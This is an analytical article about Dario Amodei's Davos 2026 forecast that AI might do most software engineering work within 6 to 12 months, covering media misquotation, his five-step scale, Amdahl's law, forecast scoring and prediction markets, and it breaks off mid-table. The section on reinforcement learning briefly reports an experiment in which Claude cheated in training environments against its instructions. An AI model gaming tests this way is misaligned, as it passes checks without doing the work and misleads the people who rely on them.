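# Dario Amodei's January 2026 forecast that AI would do software engineers' work within 6 to 12 months

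## What Amodei said at Davos

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from AI models doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". The quotation comes from the Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software and which the Forum warns may contain errors. A second transcript, in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), has the same wording for this sentence.

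Amodei and his sister Daniela led the group of former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 with a focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). He had been vice president of research at OpenAI and had also worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Anthropic sells access to Claude, its family of AI models, mostly to businesses and software developers. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that the company earned that revenue in the first half of 2026, that it sells no advertising, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after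 record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a tool that writes software, so Amodei was forecasting what his own company's products would soon be able to do.

### The question he was answering

The half-hour session was titled "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated. The other guest was Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

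Minton Beddoes first asked Amodei whether he still stood by a forecast he had given her in Paris the year before. He had told her that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, in many fields. She did not ask about engineers.

Amodei replied that he did not expect the date to turn out far wrong. AI companies, he said, would build models that were good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next generation faster, which would in turn speed up the one after it. His whole timetable for Nobel-level AI depends on this self-improvement loop. To show how far the first part of the loop had got, he said that some engineers at Anthropic now tell him, "I don't write any code anymore. I just let the model write the code." They edit the output and do "the things around it". He then forecast that AI would do software engineers'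 work within six to twelve months, and immediately turned to the question he evidently thought mattered more, which was how fast the loop would close.

He was cautious about that. He said AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and gave chips, chip manufacturing and model training time as examples. He could easily see the whole process taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. If he had to guess, he said, it would go faster than people imagine.

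Amodei's sentence about software engineers was one step in an argument about the pace of AI progress, and at that point it had little to do with employment. He qualified both how sure he was ("I don't know", "might") and how much of the work he meant ("most, maybe all"), and he gave no probability. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. On stage he kept to roughly that timeline, while agreeing that coding is easier to automate than natural science.

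Amodei used "closing the loop" to mean AI that helps to build its successor, but the phrase caused some confusion. In the podcast edition of the session, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, explained it as an AI system's ability to act, observe the result and adjust, which is a fair description of how an AI agent works but not what Amodei meant. *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) was further off, describing the loop as AI taking over software development from first creation to completion. That reading treats the automation of engineers as the end point, whereas Amodei's answer treats it as an early stage on the way to much more powerful AI.

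Amodei returned to the point at the end, when Minton Beddoes asked both men what would have changed by the time they next met. He said the biggest thing to watch was "AI systems building AI systems", which would determine whether Nobel-level AI was a few more years off or the world faced "wonders and a great emergency" before it. That loop has stayed central to Anthropic's plans. When the company filed for its share sale in October 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that closing the loop was the core of the business plan.

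### What he said about jobs

Employment came up separately, later in the half hour. Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his prediction that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs in as little as one year and at most five. According to Fortune (2026), he had told the news site Axios this in May 2025, adding that unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. She pointed out that economists had so far found no discernible effect of AI on the labour market, and asked whether the effect would take longer than he had thought.

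Amodei said his view was about the same. He had never claimed that the effect was already there when he made the prediction, but he now thought he might be seeing "just a little beginnings of it" in software and coding. (The transcript has "software encoding", which must be a mishearing.) He could see it inside Anthropic, which he expected would at some point need fewer people at the junior level and later at the intermediate level. He said Anthropic was thinking about how to handle this "in a sensible way". He did not report any cuts.

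Amodei admitted that two of his timelines "don't seem to line up": AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, yet half of entry-level jobs might take up to five years to go. He said job losses would lag behind AI's capabilities because labour markets adapt. Most people once farmed, and when machines took over that work they moved into factories and later into offices. He worried that AI would keep improving at a compounding rate and, at some point between one and five years out, overwhelm people's ability to adjust. Hassabis expected new and perhaps more meaningful jobs to appear in the near term. Amodei thought they differed over timing, and ultimately over how fast AI would become able to do the coding needed to build better AI.

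Amodei was blunter in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, also in Davos, where he applied the idea directly to engineers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates the interview to the same day. In captions reproduced in Chiang's *Read With Me*, he says that engineers who do only 10% of the work still have a job to do, or can move up a level, but "that's not going to last forever". He said whole careers built over decades might disappear. He thought society could adjust to this but saw no awareness of what was coming.

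On 20 January, Amodei's forecast for the work of software engineers covered the next six to twelve months. His forecast for entry-level office jobs in general allowed up to five years from mid-2025, or until about the middle of 2030. He gave no date for the disappearance of software engineering as an occupation.

### The work the forecast covers

Typing code is part of a software engineer's job, and often a small part. If some of a bank's customers see the same payment twice in its app, an engineer first has to find out what those customers have in common and reproduce the fault on a test machine. The engineer then has to find the cause, which may be in code that somebody else wrote years ago or in another company's system. Next, the engineer usually has to choose between a quick patch and a proper redesign. That choice depends on things that no file contains, such as what the bank has promised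 its regulator or which team is about to replace the system. The engineer writes the change only after these steps, and it may be four lines long.

The engineer submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code the team shares. Colleagues review it, and automatic tests run on it. If the reviewers accept it, someone merges it into the shared code. The team then releases the new version to customers, watches for trouble, and withdraws the change if the double payments come back or something else breaks. "End to end", the phrase Amodei used, covers this whole process, from the complaint to working software in the customer's hands. That is a far larger claim than one about writing code, such as his March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

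Coding agents made the larger claim thinkable. Earlier AI assistants suggested the next few lines while a person typed, and the person decided what to keep. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and tests its changes. If a test fails, it tries again. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one of the engineers who had stopped writing code by hand. A week after Davos, he wrote that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, according to Fortune (2026).

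These numbers would be extraordinary for an engineer working by hand, but they measure only code. A pull request can correct a spelling mistake or add a new payment system, and a daily count doesn't distinguish between them. In February, Cherny said that he still checked the code for correctness and safety, and that he did not think engineers could yet be "totally hands-off", particularly with widely used programs, according to another Fortune (2026) report. He was doing what Amodei had called the things around it. On 20 January, the models were already writing all the code for some engineers at one company. For the forecast to come true, they would also have to take over most of engineers' other work.

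Amodei spoke on 20 January 2026, so his forecast of 6 to 12 months pointed to a date between 20 July 2026 and 20 January 2027. As of early December 2026, about six weeks of that window remain.

### From the stage to the headlines

Within a day, altered versions of Amodei's forecast were circulating. A post on X from 20 January attributed to him, in quotation marks, a sentence saying that models might be doing "all of what software engineers do end-to-end". The post kept his "might" but dropped "most, maybe" before "all", making the forecast stronger. Several news reports embedded the post.

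Haider (2026) reported the forecast for the financial news service Benzinga under the headline *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*. The headline changes Amodei's "might" to "will" and turns doing engineers' work into replacing them. It also includes the quotation "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore", which a reader would take to be about Amodei himself, although he was repeating what some of his engineers had told him. The quotation in the body of the article is closer to the transcript but omits "I don't know".

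The headline of Rahul M's report for the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, has "Everything" inside quotation marks, though Amodei did not use that word in the forecast. The article itself gives his sentence with every hedge and adds that he spoke of a lot of uncertainty. Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore* also has a stronger headline than its text, with AI about to "eat the entire profession" in the headline and the full, hesitant sentence further down. People who saw only the headlines, as most presumably did, would have come away with a different forecast from those who read the articles.

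Some writers changed the claim in the text as well. Small's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* kept "could" in the headline but opened by saying that Amodei believes engineers "may soon be an extinct species". Shontell (2026), Fortune's editor-in-chief, who was in Davos that week, summarised him in *CEOs at Davos were split* as saying that engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. A day later, a colleague's article in Fortune (2026) quoted the forecast almost correctly. The boldest version was IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*, which said that Amodei "did not frame his remarks as speculation", although he had signalled that he was speculating by saying "I don't know" in the middle of the prediction.

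Amodei does believe something close to the idea that AI will eliminate engineers' jobs, and he said so twice on the same day. But he gave no date for the loss of the occupation, and these writers mistakenly applied the deadline he had set for AI doing the work. Storyboard18's *AI could take over most coding tasks within a year* (2026) made the opposite error, reducing the forecast to writing code, which Amodei said the models were already doing for some of his engineers.

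## What would count as the forecast coming true

Amodei thinks people have "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about software. He said so in February 2026, the month after Davos, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what he meant by saying that AI was almost there in software engineering. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run, already write all the lines of software in one sense, so a count of lines doesn't show how much more productive anyone has become. In the interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agreed and set out a scale with five steps:

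1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of the code.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' end-to-end tasks.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei called the first step a very weak criterion. He said that when he forecast it in March 2025, people thought he meant companies would no longer need 90% of their engineers. He described those two claims as "worlds apart".

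The third step adds end-to-end tasks. His examples were compiling programs, setting up clusters (groups of computers that work together) and environments, testing features and writing memos. Little of this is typing code. An engineer setting up a cluster may spend most of a day on permissions, settings and finding out why one machine can't reach another.

The word "today's" in the fourth step fixes the list of tasks. If engineers take on new work as AI takes over the old, AI could be doing everything an engineer did in early 2026 while engineers are as busy as ever. Amodei expects something like this. He told Patel that even at the fourth step, software engineers are not out of a job, because there are "new higher-level things they can do", such as managing. He also thinks the fifth step will happen, but he gave no date for it.

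Amodei didn't say whether 90% of tasks means 90% of their number, of the hours they take or of their value. Hours are a fairer measure than the number of tasks, because if AI corrects nine typing errors and a person redesigns the database, AI has done 90% of the tasks but hardly any of the work.

It is also unclear which tasks count as a software engineer's job. Patel argued that AI trained only on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly might never automate software engineering, since part of an engineer's job can be writing long memos about a grand vision. Amodei replied that writing such memos was the company's job, not the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. His forecast becomes easier to meet as he excludes more decision-making from the engineer's job.

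### Where the Davos forecast falls on the scale

At Davos, Amodei said AI might be doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. "Most" fits the third step best, and "all" fits the fourth. "Most" ordinarily means only more than half, so holding him to 90% is a little strict, but he chose that figure when he explained what he meant.

The forecast goes well beyond the first two steps but does not reach the fifth. Amodei (2026) distinguished it from the first two in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay dated the same month as Davos. He wrote that AI may soon "do the entire task of a software engineer end to end", and added in a footnote that this is very different from writing all of the code. If AI writes every line of code at a company by January 2027 but people still do the rest of the engineers' work, the forecast will have failed.

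His dates are harder to reconcile. At Davos he said six to twelve months. In February he told Patel that, barring some outside shock, AI would reach end-to-end coding "in one or two years", a range that starts in February 2027, just after the Davos window closes. The two forecasts are consistent if he expected AI to do most of the work within a year and all of it somewhat later. He may also have been speaking loosely both times.

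### Four readings

The five steps measure how much of the work AI does. They don't settle where it has to be doing it, and people have understood the forecast in at least four ways:

- The best AI model could do the work, if somebody gave it the access and the instructions.
- AI is doing the work at Anthropic.
- AI is doing the work across the software industry and in the many other businesses that employ programmers.
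- Nobody needs software engineers any more.

The claim in the headlines that nobody would need engineers has the least support in what Amodei said, because it belongs to the fifth step, for which he gave no date.

His phrase "what SWEs do" isn't limited to any company, so it allows the industry-wide reading. But he also believes that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, takes time even when the technology is ready. He told Patel that individual developers and start-ups adopt a tool like Claude Code many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales". The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and then its leaders have to explain the purchase to managers two levels down and plan how to roll it out to, say, 3,000 developers. Given this view, he is unlikely to have expected AI to be doing most engineering work everywhere by January 2027.

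The remaining readings are that AI could do the work and that it is actually doing the work at Anthropic. Amodei's wording favours the second. He spoke of a time when the model "is doing" the work, just after describing engineers at his own company and just before turning to the self-improvement loop, which runs inside AI companies. He judged his March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code in the same way, telling Patel that it had come true "at least at some places" and naming Anthropic and many of its customers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also chose to "charitably interpret" that earlier forecast as being about Anthropic alone in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, but still doubted that it had come true.

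We could be more lenient still and judge the forecast only by what the best model could do, but it would then be very hard to prove wrong. Whenever AI failed to take over a task, the forecast's defenders could say that the model is capable but the company hasn't given it the right access. Patel complained in the interview that people blame slow adoption for things the model can't do. Amodei answered that delays in adoption are real and are not all due to the models' limits. He is surely right that such delays exist, but they matter much less at Anthropic, which builds the model, can give it any access it likes and has a strong commercial reason to use it.

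The fairest test is whether AI is doing at least 90% of Anthropic engineers' work, from request to working software, by 20 January 2027. If it is doing more than half but less than 90%, Amodei could say it does "most" of the work in the everyday sense, but not by his own scale.

### How far 90% is from writing all the code

The gap between the second and third steps can be large. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, with 12 spent writing code, 8 testing and debugging, 6 reviewing colleagues' changes, 8 deciding what to build, and 6 releasing software and coordinating with other people. These hours are invented, and real weeks vary a lot.

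Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Writing code takes 12 of the 40 hours, so p is 0.3. If AI writes all the code and the engineer spends no time on it, s is in effect infinite and p/s is zero. The speed-up is then 1/0.7, or 1.43, so the engineer gets through 43% more work. That is a large gain, but it falls far short of replacing the engineer.

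If AI also takes over testing, debugging and reviewing, p rises to 26/40, or 0.65, and the engineer's output rises to 2.86 times what it was (1/0.35). The table extends the calculation to the rest of the week.

| Work that AI takes over completely | Hours left for the engineer | Output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.00 |
| Writing code | 28 | 1.43 |
| Writing, testing and debugging | 20 | 2.00 |
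| All of that, and reviewing | 14 | 2.86 |
| All of that, and releasing and coordinating | 8 | 5.00 |
| All of that, and half of deciding what to build | 4 | 10.00 |

In this week, AI does "most" of the work in the everyday sense once it does the writing, the testing and some of the reviewing. To reach 90%, it has to do all the releasing and coordinating and half of the deciding as well. So for this engineer, the third step depends on the work that is furthest from code and hardest to check automatically.

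The table also shows why engineers could remain in demand at that point. Someone with four hours of old work left can spend the whole week on that kind of work and produce ten times as much. Amodei made the same argument in his January essay, where he wrote that when machines do 90% of a farmer's job, people can do ten times more of the remaining 10%. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and "10xs their productivity", according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also mentioned Amdahl's law, which gives his tenfold figure when p is 0.9 and the automated part takes no time. The formula doesn't show whether anyone wants to buy ten times as much software.

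Real gains will usually be smaller than those in the table. If AI makes writing code five times faster instead of eliminating that work, the speed-up in the example drops from 1.43 to 1.32. Automating one part can also create work in another. If AI writes all the code but the extra code doubles review time from 6 hours to 12, the week's work still takes 34 hours, and output per hour rises by only 18%.

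Amodei's own estimate in February was similar. He told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He was explaining why the company with the best coding model had not pulled away from its competitors, so he probably meant the pace at which a company like Anthropic improves its AI, not the output of one engineer. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 15% to 20% means saving 13% to 17% of the total time, and this was when some of Anthropic's engineers were already writing no code.

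### Scoring a forecast that says "might"

Amodei said that AI "might" be six to twelve months away from doing this work. Taken literally, his statement won't be proved wrong if AI isn't doing the work by 20 January 2027, because he said only that it might be.

Forecasters avoid this by giving a probability, which others can grade with a Brier score. The score is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

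Suppose "might" meant 30%. If the forecast comes true, the score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, which is poor. If it fails, the score is (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, which is good. Suppose instead that "might" meant 70%. Then the score is 0.09 if the forecast comes true and 0.49 if it fails.

Anyone scoring Amodei's forecast therefore has to choose a probability before the result is known. Otherwise, an admirer can say he was confident if the forecast succeeds and just speculating if it fails, and give him a score of 0.09 either way. A critic can do the reverse and always give him 0.49.

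Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.37 by saying 30% out of caution, and 0.30 by claiming certainty to attract attention.

It isn't obvious what probability to assign to Amodei's forecast. "I think" and a range as narrow as six to twelve months sound like a best guess, which would put the chance at half or more. "I don't know" suggests a lower number, and so does the "one or two years" he gave Patel a few weeks later. One sensible compromise is to score "most" and "maybe all" separately, at 70% and 30%. If AI then does most of the work at Anthropic but not all of it, he scores 0.09 on both. If it does less than most of it, he scores 0.49 on "most" and 0.09 on "all".

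Even when a forecaster chooses a probability carefully, we can learn little about their skill from a single outcome, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. We need many forecasts to judge it.

### What forecasting sites have asked

No public forecasting question seems to cover the Davos statement itself. The nearest is *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions. It takes its claim from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. The question resolves on 1 February 2027, twelve days after Amodei's window closes. It resolves YES only if an AI agent can replace any human developer in 100% of their technical work, including designing systems and monitoring them once they are running. Only work specific to AI research is exempt.

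Traders put the chance of a YES at 40% in August 2025. By June 2026, a month before the forecast window opened, it had fallen to 8%, according to Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets. Those odds don't tell us much about Amodei's forecast, because the question requires AI to do all of the work, not just most of it. Under its original rules, a single legitimate coding benchmark that people can do and AI hasn't mastered is enough for a NO. Only 54 people had traded on it, and at least one may not have been betting on the probability alone. An early comment reads "If Yes we are doomed therefore no", which is a reasonable basis for a bet but doesn't show how likely the commenter thought a YES was.

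Traders gave higher odds to an easier test. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes a prediction that AI will be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches. Its creator decided to judge this by whether there is an established consensus by the end of the year that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, and in March 2026 traders gave that a 48% chance. Another question was whether a model would be good, cheap and fast enough to replace an engineer at one company, ZeroPath. The sample tasks were ordinary, such as fixing an error that a monitoring service had flagged or moving a data store from one cloud provider to another. A commenter on the Manifold page objected that a company may have many reasons to keep its staff even when AI could do their work, so the absence of layoffs wouldn't prove that AI can't. The same objection applies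 to judging the Davos forecast by employment figures.

On 6 January 2026, two weeks before Amodei spoke at Davos, Manifold's question *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* resolved NO. It described an AI that could take a task in plain language, change the code, write tests, submit a pull request and discuss the requirements with managers, at the level of a new graduate. So at least one adjudicator thought AI could not yet do a beginner's job from start to finish shortly before Amodei forecast that it might do all software engineers' work within a year.

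Another market, Manifold's *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States*, used official statistics to compare employment in June 2026 with June 2025. It grew out of a public bet between a venture capitalist and a journalist. In May 2026, traders gave a 69% chance of an increase. Neither an increase nor a decrease would settle Amodei's forecast, because employment can rise while AI does most of the work developers used to do, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

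The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder", which a leading AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to Amodei's fourth step, because without engineers the company would need AI to do every part of the job at least passably. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, well after Amodei's window.

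No company is likely to run that experiment, so the group has to estimate the date indirectly. It first used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to count as an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and project that forward.

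By November the group's timelines had become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. That is a harder test than Amodei's, and most of 2027 falls after his deadline of January 20.

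## The case for the forecast

At Davos, Amodei's only evidence that AI might soon do engineers' work was that some of his own engineers had stopped writing code. He gave most of his other reasons in his February interview with Patel and some in his January essay. He argued that a computer can check whether code works, so an AI company can train models on huge numbers of coding tasks without paying anyone to grade the results. He also argued that more training has so far kept producing better models, and that a software project's files contain much of what a newcomer would need to learn about it. Because better coding models help to build the next models, he expected progress to speed up.

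### How a passing test trains a model

Amodei told Patel that he was "very confident on tasks that can be verified", and that he was certain AI would be able to do end-to-end coding within ten years. He had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

Checking matters so much because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. For the bank whose app shows some payments twice, the trainers give the model the app's files, the complaint and a way to run programs, and they hold back a set of tests. One test loads an affected customer's account and checks that each payment appears once. Others check that the rest of the app still works.

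The model then makes, say, eight separate attempts, which differ because it chooses each step partly at random. An attempt that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. A common version of the method compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. It does this without anyone having to work out which step fixed the fault. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so trainers need tasks that the model solves on some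 attempts but not others.

A company can repeat this over a vast number of tasks, paying only for the computing. This wouldn't work for novels, because people would have to read them and would disagree about their quality.

The weakness of training on tests is that the model is rewarded for passing them, which isn't quite the same as doing the work. In his January essay, Amodei described an experiment in which Claude cheated in training environments that made cheating possible, although its instructions told it not to. Even when a model passes honestly, a test can show that double payments have stopped, but not that a quick patch was wiser than redesigning the system.

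### More training has kept working

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first researchers to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He told Patel he has held the same basic view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few ingredients, including computing power, plenty of varied data, and a training goal that still works at very large scale.

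For years, the main evidence that models improve with more training came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern. He said other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose in a "log-linear" way with training time, and that Anthropic was seeing this across a wide variety of tasks.

"Log-linear" means that multiplying the amount of training by the same factor always adds the same number of points. If going from 10 units of training to 100 raises a score from 40 to 50, reaching 60 will take 1,000 units. The gains are dependable, but each requires far more training than the last, so this part of the argument holds only while companies can keep multiplying what they spend.

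The forecast has some outside support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which companies train largely by reinforcement learning.

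Patel objected, drawing loosely on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that if these models could learn as people do, companies wouldn't have to build special practice environments to teach them Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the aim is to train a model on enough different things that it can handle new ones, rather than to teach it every skill. He had seen this happen with text. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow range of literary writing and did poorly on anything else. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web text and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue the pattern, a rough statistical calculation on data it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

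The forecast depends heavily on Amodei being right that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, because AI can't do 90% of an engineer's work without doing some things that no test can grade, such as deciding what to build. Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on checkable tasks showed a lack of faith that the models generalise. Amodei said the reverse was true, and that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to the rest, though he didn't say how much. He also described a way he could be wrong, in which AI masters all the checkable tasks and many of those skills carry over, but not enough of them.

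### Learning the job from the files

Patel said he still hires people for tasks that should suit a language model perfectly, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said the model does "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't coach it to improve as he would an employee. A good video editor spends months learning his tastes and his audience's.

Amodei thinks this matters much less for coding. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's codebase, the code behind its products. A model can read the codebase into its context, the text it can consider at once. He said a context of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He also said the model's lack of a year's experience at the company is "not high up on the list" of complaints he sees about Claude Code.

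Patel answered that this may be why coding has advanced so fast. Programmers keep a record of their work in files, and people in few other occupations do. If he is right, that is a good reason to expect AI to take over software engineering before most office work, but it doesn't suggest that other jobs will follow quickly.

Even for engineers, the files are incomplete, because code records what a team decided but often not why. Companies can narrow that gap by writing more down and letting the model read their messages. Amodei also thought there was a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two, though he didn't think most of what he predicted depended on it.

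### The self-improvement loop

Amodei's last reason is that AI speeds up its own development. He wrote in his January essay that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work on its next models, and that one generation might be building the next on its own in as little as one to two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, saying that full self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

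Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, with 6 months of research and programming and 6 months of training runs and waiting for chips. Each generation doubles the speed of the research and programming but can't shorten the rest. The next generation takes 9 months, the one after it 7.5, and the one after that 6.75. Development keeps getting faster but never takes less than 6 months, unless AI also shortens the training runs or the wait for chips.

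Patel asked why, if AI was already speeding up AI development, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept overtaking one another every few months, when the company with the best coding model should have built a growing lead. Amodei answered that the effect had been too small to notice until recently. He described it as snowballing, with AI adding perhaps 10% to the pace of progress, then 20%, 25% and 40%. He also said that rivals were using Anthropic's models too.

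This reason probably supports the forecast about engineers less than it supports his forecast of Nobel-level AI. Anthropic releases new models every few months, so the loop can repeat only a few times in six to twelve months. If AI takes over most engineering work by January 2027, the main cause will be training on checkable tasks.

### How far Hassabis agrees

Demis Hassabis, who shared the stage with Amodei at Davos, accepts the first part of the argument. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says it is a little easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics, "partly because they're verifiable". A chemist who designs a new compound may have to make and test it before knowing whether the design was right, and that takes time.

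He also thinks that although today's models can solve problems people set them, coming up with the question or the theory is much harder. He suspects it may take "one or two missing ingredients".

He could "definitely see" the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics. He was unsure that it would run without a person involved in messier fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. In some of those fields, he said, the loop might require AGI, in which case it couldn't help researchers build AGI. He also counts robotics as part of AGI, and physical machines would slow the loop further. If self-improvement isn't enough, he expects researchers to need other advances, such as models that keep learning after training.

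None of this contradicts Amodei's forecast about software engineers. Hassabis did not say when AI would do their work, but his doubts are about what happens after AI has mastered coding. Those doubts would apply to the forecast only if much of an engineer's job resembled the messier fields, and deciding what to build arguably does.

### "By what metric?"

Amodei gave his five-step scale when Patel asked by what metric AI was "almost there" in software engineering. The scale made his claim clearer but did not measure how far AI had got.

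Patel then asked where all the new software was. People said they were starting a lot of projects with Claude Code, but he didn't see a "renaissance of software" with many features that wouldn't otherwise exist. He said that jobs are complicated, and that automating one self-contained part of them might yield less than people expect, even if Claude Code never needed him to step in.

Amodei agreed that this was a reason change would not be instant, but he still expected it to be very fast. He pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but it had not by the third quarter, when revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

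That is strong evidence that customers find the models worth paying for, but it doesn't answer Patel's question about what those customers were producing. A company might spend heavily on AI because it ships twice as many useful features, or because every engineer wants the tool and nobody has yet measured the result. Patel raised this second possibility, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got less done. Amodei said the gain inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous." He argued that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the results in its model launches. He may be right about Anthropic, but the launches can't show how much later they would have come without AI.

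### Fast capability, slower diffusion

Amodei explains the missing software more fully by distinguishing what the models can do from how quickly people adopt them. He thinks the models' capabilities are rising exponentially, and he expects adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology but still to lag behind. Much of the delay comes from small jobs, such as changing security permissions or rewriting an old program that checks software before its release. He said the model can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to.

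Amodei plans Anthropic's spending around an expected lag between AI's capabilities and the revenue from them. He told Patel he had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a year or two away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years, or at a stretch five. A company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and its growth came one year late, it would go bankrupt, so he was buying much less.

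Patel was not persuaded and said, "I feel like diffusion is cope," meaning a comforting excuse people use when a model can't do something. He thought a company should find it easier to take on AI than a new employee, because AI can read all of the company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a company that has vetted one copy of a model can have as many more as it likes. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He thought the most likely explanation was that people can do things the models can't.

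Amodei conceded that he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI" and held back only by slow adoption. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know it. But he insisted that the lag in adoption was real. Hassabis had said something similar at Davos, where he argued that even the people building these models are too busy to explore everything the current ones can do.

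Both men have a point, and cases where adoption is easy help distinguish their explanations. Patel is one such case, since he has no legal department to satisfy and has spent years building AI tools for his own use, but he still hires people to pick clips. For software, the best case is Anthropic, where slow adoption can explain very little.

### Whether the forecast has moved

Amodei attached dates to several related predictions in the first weeks of 2026.

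| When he said it | What AI would do | How soon | Period that implies |
|---|---|---|---|
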